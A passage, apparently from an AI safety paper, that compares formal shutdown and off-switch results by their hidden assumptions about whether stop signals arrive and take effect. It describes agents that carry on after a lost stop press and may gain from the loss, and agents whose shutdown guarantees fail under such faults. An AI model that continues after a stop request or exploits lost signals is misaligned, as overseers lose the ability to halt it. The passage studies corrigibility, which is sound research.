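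A check is feasible over a limited number of steps (Proposition 5). But an agent passes only if its probability of a violation is zero, and continuing after the person chooses "off" is a violation. If a continue-by-default line can lose stop signals, every agent that does useful work would fail, whether or not an attacker had tampered with it. An audit of a real system would have to allow a small rate of lost stop signals and measure that rate separately from the agent's conduct.

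### The results side by side

The table covers this section's results and the three main results. "Silent" means the result relies on an undiscussed assumption about the signal.

| Result | Assumption about the signal | Stated or silent | What survives a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | A press counts once the agent observes it | Silent about lost presses | Shutdown after an observed press. After a lost one the agent carries on, and it may gain from the loss |
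| Safe interruptibility | An interruption takes effect at once, apart from a share that the agent ignores | The ignored share is stated, losses on the way are not | What the agent learns, but not protection from the danger |
| Off-switch game | The person's answer always takes effect, at once | Silent, built into the rules | Waiting survives lost stops, but not frequent false stops or long delays |
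| *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* | The same | Silent, built into the rules | The assistant's reasons to act alone. Its reasons to ask survive only if faults are rare enough |
| Shutdown instructability | Every request leads to a shutdown | Stated, as part of the definition | The guarantee survives random false stops, and lost stops only if the possible harm is limited |
| Shutdown alignment | None, unless the agent is uncertain about the person's values | Stated | The guarantee of benefit, but not the person's control |
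| Nayebi's ranked objectives | The person's answer takes effect | Built into the rules, and missing from the error bounds | Waiting survives any fault, stopping does not |
| Nayebi's impossibility result | The agent's own "off" action always works | Stated | All of it, for any λ below 1 |
| Thornley's theorem | A press leads to shutdown | Built into the set-up | The direction of the incentive, while λ + φ is below 1 |
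| Krakovna and Kramar's theorem | The agent's own shutdown action always works | Built into the set-up | The conclusion, if one accepts the assumption about learning |
| Agents with no preference about length | A stop only changes how long the agent runs | Silent | Indifference to faults that change only the length, but no guarantee of stopping |
| Thorstad's shutdown requests | The agent receives the request and recognises it | Silent about loss, repair set aside | The agent's reason to comply, if the request arrives and false alarms are rare |
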